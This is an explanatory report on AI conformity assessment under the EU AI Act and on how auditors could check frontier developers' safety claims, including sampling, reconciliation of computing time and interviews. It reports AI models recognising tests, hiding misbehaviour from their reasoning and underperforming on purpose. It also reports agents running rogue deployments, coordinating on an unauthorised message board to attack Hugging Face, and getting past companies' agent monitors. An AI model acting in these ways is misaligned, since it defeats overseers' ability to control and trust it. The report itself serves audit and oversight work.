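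Point 4.3 gives the reviewers full access, including remote access, to the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. ("Validation data" here means only the examples that developers use to adjust a model during development.) This access can reveal problems that the company's summary leaves out. Suppose the stadium company reports no false alarms in a test on 10,000 people, and the reviewers find that only 300 of them were over 70. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate for people over 70 could be as high as 1%. At a match with 2,000 spectators of that age, stewards might wrongly stop 20 of them.

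Under point 4.4, the notified body can ask the company for more evidence or more tests. If the company tests another 3,000 people over 70 and gets no false alarms, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or two spectators per match. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". This is stricter than the rule for medical devices, which lets the notified body ask the manufacturer to run a missing test. But the duty applies only when the notified body is dissatisfied, and TÜV Rheinland was satisfied with PIP's quality system 12 times. A notified body that wants to keep a client can avoid the work by accepting the company's tests.

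Under point 4.5, the notified body can access the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only after it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must also give reasons for its request. The body can presumably run its own tests on the finished software without this access, since point 4.4 would otherwise mean little. But a model that recognises tests could pass all of them, and searching inside the model for signs of this would require the parameters.

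If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

After certification, point 5 of Annex VII requires periodic audits to check that the company still follows its quality system. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the software, and the auditors may run more tests. Unlike the medical device rules, Annex VII doesn't specify how often the auditors must return or mention unannounced visits or reconciliation.

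In *Schmitt*, TÜV had no general duty to test implants because the rule used the word "may". A court could read the "may" in point 5 the same way. A notified body that assesses AI in a medical device must still follow the stricter medical device rules, but the stadium company's auditors don't have to.

The developer must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. But for systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer described it in advance and the notified body assessed it with the rest of the file. This avoids a new assessment every time the system learns something, but the notified body has to judge in advance how much the system might change.

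### AI inside regulated products

When AI is part of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure for that product, which then includes the AI requirements. If a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays, the notified body that assesses it as a medical device also assesses it as an AI system. Article 43(3) specifies which parts of Annex VII the notified body must add to its usual work, and these parts have changed.

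In 2024 lawmakers included the checks on data, tests and models but not the check on the Article 17 quality system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed nearly the opposite. BSI (2026), a notified body, says in its recommendations on the proposal that auditors would assess the quality system but lose the right to review or test data sets.

| Part of Annex VII | 2024 wording | November 2025 proposal | Final text, July 2026 |
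|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the quality system (point 3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to data sets (4.3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Further tests, including the body's own (4.4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access to the model (4.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retraining if the data fails (4.6, fifth paragraph) | Yes | No | Yes |

The 2024 gap was smaller in practice than it looks in the table, because medical device auditors already examine a manufacturer's quality system under their own rules. But Article 43(3) did not require them to check the AI-specific parts. The European Parliament and Council describe the amendment as partly a technical correction, to bring the assessment into line with what developers already have to do.

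BSI warned that auditors without access to the data could miss bias, gaps and inappropriate uses of data. BSI earns money from assessments, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them broad. It may also have overstated the loss for medical devices, because the Medical Device Regulation separately allows notified bodies to ask for tests. Its main argument is still sound. An audit of the stadium company's quality system could confirm that it has a procedure for balancing its test photographs, but the auditors would have to look at the photographs to find that only 300 show people over 70.

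The final text restores every check the Commission had proposed to drop and adds the surveillance audits in point 5. For AI in these products, European law therefore requires notified bodies to inspect both the process and the product. This decision shows which checks lawmakers were willing to rely on, but they offered no evidence about which check finds more problems.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without a notified body, if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when they add AI to a product, as long as they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for the AI system.

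### Products that could leave the Act's direct scope

The combined inspection applies only to products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and their AI requirements have to come from each product's own legislation. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions these requirements must reflect includes Article 17 but not Annex VII. The machinery rules will therefore determine whether auditors of AI in machines have the same access to data and models.

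Medical devices remain in Section A for now. BSI reported that some members of the European Parliament had proposed moving the Section A laws to Section B, and said the idea came from discussions about simplifying the medical device rules. BSI opposed the move, which would reduce the role of notified bodies like itself. The July regulation did not move medical devices to Section B, but the separate reform of medical device law is still before the Parliament, so the move could be proposed again.

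Even within Section A, the AI requirements may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product rules already give equal or better protection, and developers will then be able to skip the matching parts of the Act, possibly including parts of Article 17. The overall level of protection must stay the same, but that will be hard to judge before anyone has experience with either set of rules.

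### Later deadlines

The July regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for the eight sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

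Systems already on the market at the deadline get more time. If the stadium company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to launch just before the deadline. Many may not benefit for long because they update AI software often, but someone will have to decide which updates are significant. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

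### When the Commission arranges the audit

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing a few high-risk systems before sale. These systems need an outside assessment and either were built by a company on its own general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. AI in regulated products mostly stays with the usual notified bodies, so the AI Office will deal mainly with biometric systems.

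The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. BSI noted that the original proposal said only that the Commission "may" do so. The developer still pays the notified body directly, unlike in the Gujarat experiment. A developer that can't choose its auditor can't look for a lenient one, although the auditor may still hope to win other business from the developer. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does it badly. BSI asked for clear criteria for choosing among notified bodies, but the final article contains none.

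The AI Office can also investigate these systems after they go on sale. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep documents. They can also bring in independent auditors, and the company risks a fine if it gives them misleading information. Notified bodies cannot impose fines, so the AI Office would be in a much stronger position against a developer that hid test results. But the AI Office has no duty to inspect regularly.

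### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, deals with quality systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that wrote the standard, says it covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life, in any sector. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* says the October 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls that a company can put in place and an auditor can check.

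Companies already had two international standards, ISO 9001 for quality in general and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. BSI (2026) compared both with Article 17 in a webinar and found that neither covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO 9001 has only general rules on design, and companies can choose which ISO/IEC 42001 controls to apply. A company certified to both could therefore still fail to meet Article 17.

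Sources give different publication dates for EN 18286 because standards organisations publish a standard before the Commission decides whether to recognise it. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates EN 18286's adoption to 12 July 2026, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert reports that the citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives October as the publication date.

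The October date is the one that matters legally, because the presumption of compliance begins with the citation. If a company could satisfy EN 18286 by logging only its final test runs, an auditor would find it harder to use Article 17 to insist on seeing the earlier runs. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

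The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. EN 18286 still went from request to citation in less than three and a half years, compared with a European average of six. The other standards for high-risk systems were still under development in October 2026. For now, a developer can follow EN 18286 to organise its tests, but no cited standard specifies how accurate a system for recognising faces or reading X-rays should be.

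### Too few auditors who know AI

Notified bodies need a separate designation for the AI Act, and it is hard to find a reliable count of those that have one. Progress has been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states still haven't appointed the authorities that will designate notified bodies to audit AI medical devices.

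To avoid a bottleneck, lawmakers let notified bodies that already assess Section A products also assess the AI in those products. These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. In the meantime, they need evidence from their existing designation that they are independent and have competent staff.

BSI points out a flaw in the last condition. When authorities designated a notified body for medical devices, they checked whether its staff understood medical devices, but they did not check for the skills the AI Act requires because the Act did not yet exist. A body could therefore be very good at assessing artificial hips but have nobody who can tell whether a test set is too small. BSI still wants authorities to treat the AI designation as an extension of the existing one. That would save time without much risk if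 they examined the new skills properly.

Authorities will describe each body's competence with a list of codes for products, biometric uses and types of AI technology. Conventional machine learning has five codes, which separate images from text, for instance. Generative AI has only one, so a body that knows image generators would get the same code as one that knows language models. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, share a code with all other "emerging" technologies. The Commission can add codes, but until it does, the official list will be of little help to a manufacturer looking for an auditor who understands agents.

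## What would an auditor of a frontier AI developer examine?

The AI Act's inspections cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. Nobody has settled what an auditor should examine at these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

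An auditor could start by picking one item and following it through the records, as the auditor at the hip factory did. Suppose the developer that announced no failures on 1,000 safety test prompts has also published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers it tests for and which results would stop a release. The framework allows a release only if the model helps with fewer than one in 1,000 requests for nerve agent instructions.

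### Following the 1,000-prompt claim

| Part of the process | Evidence to request | Example of a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat behind the test | Description of who might misuse the model, and how | The description mentions attackers who split a request into harmless-looking parts, but no prompt does this |
| Test design | Dated test plan, source of the prompts, grading rule, pass limit | The plan has too few prompts to show that the model meets the limit |
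| Effort to draw out abilities | Attack methods, attempts per prompt, hours spent | The framework requires attacks by experts, but testers only asked plain questions |
| Model version | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, and their settings | The fingerprints differ and nobody repeated the test |
| Run records | Log of every run, including abandoned ones | Three runs have no result and no explanation |
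| Independent review | Reviewers' comments, the replies, and whom the reviewers report to | The person who wrote the prompts also approved the results |
| Release decision | Signed decision and the evidence the signer had seen | The release came two days before the test report |
| Re-testing | List of changes since the test, and the rule for repeating it | The developer replaced a safety filter and repeated nothing |

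Most of these nonconformities are breaches of the developer's own rules. That makes them hard to dispute, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague rules, because a framework that promises only "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. An auditor should therefore report a rule that is too vague to check as a problem in itself.

The auditor would examine the threat first because a test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test that might only measure general knowledge of microbiology. The auditor would ask which kind of attacker each group of the 1,000 prompts represents.

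The auditor can find a flaw in this example's test design without running any tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 prompts with no failures show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is three times what the framework allows. To show that the rate was within the limit, the developer needed about 3,000 independent prompts with no failures.

Attackers also try more than once, so the auditor would check how many times the testers tried each prompt. If the model helps on one attempt in 1,000, ten attempts at a prompt have only about a 1% chance of exposing the failure. The developer's budget matters too. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, replied that very expensive supporting software might let the model do hour-long programming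 tasks reliably.

The fingerprint in the table is a short code computed from the model file. The code changes if any part of the file does. It identifies the model but not the filters and instructions around it, so the auditor needs a record of those too. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

A change can go unnoticed for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's document of that name, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous requests or answers. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise one of its past risk ratings for the worse. An auditor would ask which routine check should have found the gap and who was responsible for running it.

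### Independent validation in banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told American banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them and did not depend on their use. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that banks use to judge borrowers and estimate losses. Validators were to examine the theory and data behind each model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened.

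The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means that reviewers need enough expertise to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed. An auditor can look for evidence of both at an AI developer. If a reviewer has approved 40 tests without asking for a change, the tests may all have been well designed, or the reviewer may have no influence.

Bank validators can be employees of the bank, so Kim and colleagues list SR 11-7 among tools for internal governance. But government examiners can inspect the validators' work, which gives the validators a reason to take it seriously. Banks also get better feedback than AI developers do. A bank that expects 2% of its borrowers to default can count the defaults a year later, while a developer that expects nobody to make a nerve agent with its model learns little if a year passes without anyone doing so.

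### Four levels of assurance

How much of the programme an auditor can complete depends on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much it could have found. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
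| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, any relevant decision or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
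| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor could question the threat description and the test design, but would take the developer's word for most of the rest. Most of the programme needs AAL-2, where auditors repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether the developer followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

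A random sample can easily miss selectively reported results. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, five of which are each the best of many runs, and an AAL-2 auditor examines the logs for 20 results chosen at random. The auditor has about a 59% chance of choosing none of the five. Choosing results close to a pass limit would make the auditor more likely to find one, since developers have the most reason to rerun those tests.

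Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company. A developer may have both a carefully tested public model and an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers. An audit of the 1,000-prompt claim could be right about the public model but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is a reason for auditors to ask for a list of all models before choosing which one to examine.

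### Narrower proposals

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 guidance describes three kinds of "confirmatory" assessment, in which an outsider checks work the developer has already done. Assessors can repeat tests, usually those with surprising results or results near a danger threshold. They can also review the method without running anything, or examine the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe.

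The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Repeating a test may require secret infrastructure and a nearly identical copy of the model. A review of methods can't catch a mistake that happens only when the test runs. A review of the argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, not how they behave under stress. These limits are a good reason to combine the three approaches, which the Forum allows but does not require.

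The Forum represents the companies that auditors would examine. Under its guidance, developers decide when outsiders come in and how deeply they look. The Forum writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and it excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing from its scope.

In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review would catch the developer that released its model two days before the test report, but it would catch a dangerously high limit in the framework only if the reviewer could also criticise the framework.

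Kim and colleagues offer materials closer to an auditor's working papers, though for AI systems in general. They start with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. Auditors then interview everyone involved, including users and the people the system affects, and score the system against a table of good practices. They record the results and recommended improvements in a report template. A chart for the 1,000 prompts would show if nobody was responsible for re-testing.

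The research team tried its method on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The team reports that the method worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. The team also learned that auditors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment matters. The results are encouraging, but the trials were small, the team applied its own method, and neither tool poses the kind of danger that frontier developers test for.

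### What outside reviewers have found

METR has published the fullest record of outside reviews of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues count its work on Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits, although three of Brundage's many co-authors work at METR.

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and written answers to questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to hide an ability and had never seen it underperform on purpose.

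Anthropic first answered one of those questions by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its misbehaviour out of its reasoning, as Google's accidental penalty showed. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Repeating Anthropic's tests would probably not have revealed the mistake, since the problem was in the training history.

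METR's draft review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original issues. METR still thought Opus 4 could have misaligned goals without writing about them, but it agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model's abilities were limited.

Some of METR's checks were limited. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It also planned to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one employee when it published. If one employee in ten knew of something that contradicted the company's answers, one random interview would have a 90% chance of missing it, and 20 would have about a 12% chance.

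Later reviews were more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about the model's usefulness and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but its own tests and the lack of public signs of such automation supported it. A reader who checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would have missed that its method was unreliable.

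METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, but still objects that the argument ignores how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

In a broader exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

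The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could withdraw at any point before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not have told the public. An undisclosed withdrawal creates the same problem as an unreported test run, because readers see only the companies that stayed. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions.

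Anthropic then widened access considerably. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show the difference this makes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. It was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. METR staff could also use extensive internal data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published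 two weeks later. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

If experts with that much access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is probably too vague to base a release decision on. An auditor would report this as a finding about test design, whether or not the model had actually crossed the threshold.

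The public can't examine most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. Readers learned METR's main conclusions and what kinds of evidence were missing, but they had to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see, much as investors trust an accountant who has seen the books.

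Other work has focused on particular controls. METR lists a review of the test methods for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in October 2025, and two exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system in March 2026 and, with an employee of Redwood Research, in OpenAI's in October. An audit of the documents alone would probably have recorded only that both companies had a monitoring system.

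Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported the launch of Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, in January. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says AVERI aims to make frontier auditing possible rather than become the main auditor, though it plans to run pilot audits. It does not appear to have published a completed audit.

### What the law requires

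These reviews were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so some of the nonconformities in the audit programme would also break the law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the state has to find these violations by other means.

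New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law, and the act is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators test the model, so a developer could satisfy this part of the code without showing anyone its complete run records.

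Brundage and colleagues found that the European code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the two state laws fully cover only information security. None of these rules fully covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep that promise by hiring someone to test its models, without opening its validation process to anyone.

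### Secrecy, staff and independence

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A stolen model or leaked training method could help criminals or competitors, and every outsider with access adds a risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. To limit the damage from leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for the most sensitive unreleased models. Auditors can also read some documents only on the company's premises. These precautions reduce the risk of giving auditors access, but they do less to address the public's complaint about redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, so that at least one reader outside management can compare the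 conclusions with the evidence.

Qualified auditors are scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum also says few organisations can do this work well. Money may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Their combined investment of at least $400 million a year would fund 80 AAL-3 audits a year at an assumed $5 million each, far more than the number of frontier developers. Training people takes longer than funding the work. But much of the audit programme, such as comparing dates, signatures and model fingerprints, needs a careful auditor more than an AI researcher. Specialists could concentrate on the threat, the test design and the attacks.

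Without a settled standard, two auditors could examine the same developer and disagree about whether it passed. The Forum notes that results are already hard to compare for this reason. Auditors can start from the developer's own framework, as SB 53 does, but someone eventually has to judge whether the framework is good enough. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

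The objection about independence is harder to answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself disclosed the social ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects to the comparison, with reason, since a bank can't remove its supervisors.

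METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that METR's reviews are not a formality. But these disagreements don't solve the problem of authority. One possible remedy is for someone with power over the company, rather than its managers, to commission the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a role in choosing its board, is a candidate. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

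## How could an auditor detect falsified or selected evidence?

Even an auditor with broad access and no ties to the developer works mostly from the developer's own records. PIP left its industrial silicone out of its purchasing records, so an auditor could have checked every recorded purchase without finding a false entry. An AI developer could likewise leave test runs out of its records.

Financial auditors check separately whether records are true (accuracy) and whether any are missing (completeness). To check accuracy, they pick a record and look for proof that the event happened. To check completeness, they start from independent evidence of an event and look for its record.

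### Sampling for accuracy

Suppose the developer with the 1,000 safety test prompts gives its auditor a log of 2,000 test runs of all kinds. The auditor picks 59 entries at random and compares each with the model's original answers, the grades and the fingerprint of the model file. If 5% of the log's entries were defective, the chance that all 59 would be sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If all 59 are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the log's entries are defective. The length of the log hardly matters, so 59 would also be enough for 200,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are defective, the auditor would need to check 299 entries and find them all sound.

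With a limit of 5%, this log could still contain almost 100 defective entries, and the developer might only need to falsify the nerve agent test. The auditor should therefore check every test that a release depends on and sample the rest.

The calculation fails if the developer supplies an incomplete list. Suppose the developer carried out 2,100 runs and deleted the 100 with the worst results. The auditor could check all 2,000 remaining entries and find every one sound. Random sampling doesn't help, because the deleted runs can't be sampled.

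### Tracing for completeness

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents had coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the researchers checked whether they had all the evidence.

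OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours activity the company already knows about. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

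The investigators then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators could read a bit over 90% of that activity.

An auditor could check a test log in the same way, by picking jobs from the system that assigns work to the computers and looking for each one in the log. This works only if nobody has removed the same jobs from both. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

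### Reconciling computing time

An auditor could have checked PIP's gel purchases against its implant sales. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the gel is computing time, which can be measured in processor-hours. A processor-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

Suppose computing logs show 40,000 processor-hours of test runs in the months before a release. The auditor repeats a few of the reported tests to measure how long they take, and estimates that all the reported tests used 28,000 hours. The developer must account for the other 12,000 hours.

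| Processor-hours | Developer's explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | Reported tests | Test reports and the auditor's timings |
| 5,000 | Runs that crashed | Error messages and partial results |
| 4,000 | Tests of a version it abandoned | Dated results and the decision to drop the version |
| 3,000 | None | None |

If one run of the 1,000-prompt test takes 200 hours, the last 3,000 hours were enough for 15 more runs. A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of completing one run without a failure, but about a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 16 runs. The published result is therefore much weaker evidence until the developer explains how the 3,000 hours were used. The unexplained hours don't prove that anyone hid a test, since a researcher may have labelled an experiment badly. The auditor could ask for a new run and watch it.

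A dishonest developer could label its extra test runs as training, and the test log would still balance. To catch this, the auditor would have to reconcile all the company's computing time. A company with 100,000 chips has about 72 million processor-hours a month. Hidden tests that used 3,000 hours would be 0.004% of that, far too little to notice. Reconciling the total is much better at finding a large hidden training run than a few hidden tests. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

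### Asking outsiders, and asking without warning

A cloud provider that rents chips to the developer knows how many hours it billed. If the auditor writes to the provider directly, the developer can't alter the reply. The auditor can also check contractors' bills. If a company that grades answers billed for 16,000 of them and the developer reported one run of 1,000, the auditor should ask about the other 15,000.

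Confirmations like these show how much work was done but not what the results were. They also don't cover tests that a developer runs and grades on its own computers. Some providers also have a stake in the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

Unannounced requests give a developer less time to alter or remove records. An auditor might ask on Tuesday morning for the complete records of a run that finished on Monday night. This would catch a developer that alters or removes records before an audit, but not one that falsifies them as it creates them.

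The OpenAI investigation left little room for surprise. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. The end date was reasonable, because the attack on Hugging Face had stopped by then. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were outside the scope, as was the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

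### Checking the model itself

An auditor who has the model files can compare the fingerprints of the tested and released versions. But often the auditor can only send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI gave METR (2026) this kind of access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation in June.

Brundage and colleagues suggest instead comparing two models' statistical signatures, the characteristic patterns in their answers. This could reveal that a developer supplied a safer model for testing than the one it sells. However, researchers don't yet know how reliable signatures are, and have done little work on whether signatures can detect a changed filter or new instructions.

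A developer could also use the right model but tamper with its answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* with 1,500 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Their auditing program had to decide whether each reported answer was the model's real response or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations helped the program most. Faking all the calculations that should lead to an answer is harder than changing the answer itself. These classifiers were far simpler than a frontier model, so the experiment supports asking for internal access but doesn't show how well it would work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

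An auditor who reruns a test with new prompts can detect invented results and a model that has memorized the published test. The auditor should keep the prompts secret until the run begins. The developer may have a copy afterwards, so Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep the prompts or train on them. They also suggest adding marker text to the prompts to help auditors detect later whether a developer broke that promise. Rerunning the test with new prompts doesn't reveal runs that the developer left out of its results.

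### Staff who know

Employees may know about test runs that are missing from every log. The investigators at OpenAI spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Interviews can expose fraud only if the auditor chooses whom to interview and staff can talk without their managers finding out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that one measure under discussion is to have a developer's employees observe outside evaluators as they work. This might protect trade secrets, but it would make confidential interviews very difficult.

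Some employees will go to the authorities without waiting for an auditor. If ten people know that a developer deleted test runs, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 65%. If only two people know, the chance falls to 19%. Whistleblowing therefore works best against fraud that needs many participants, and laws against retaliation can make each of them more likely to report it.

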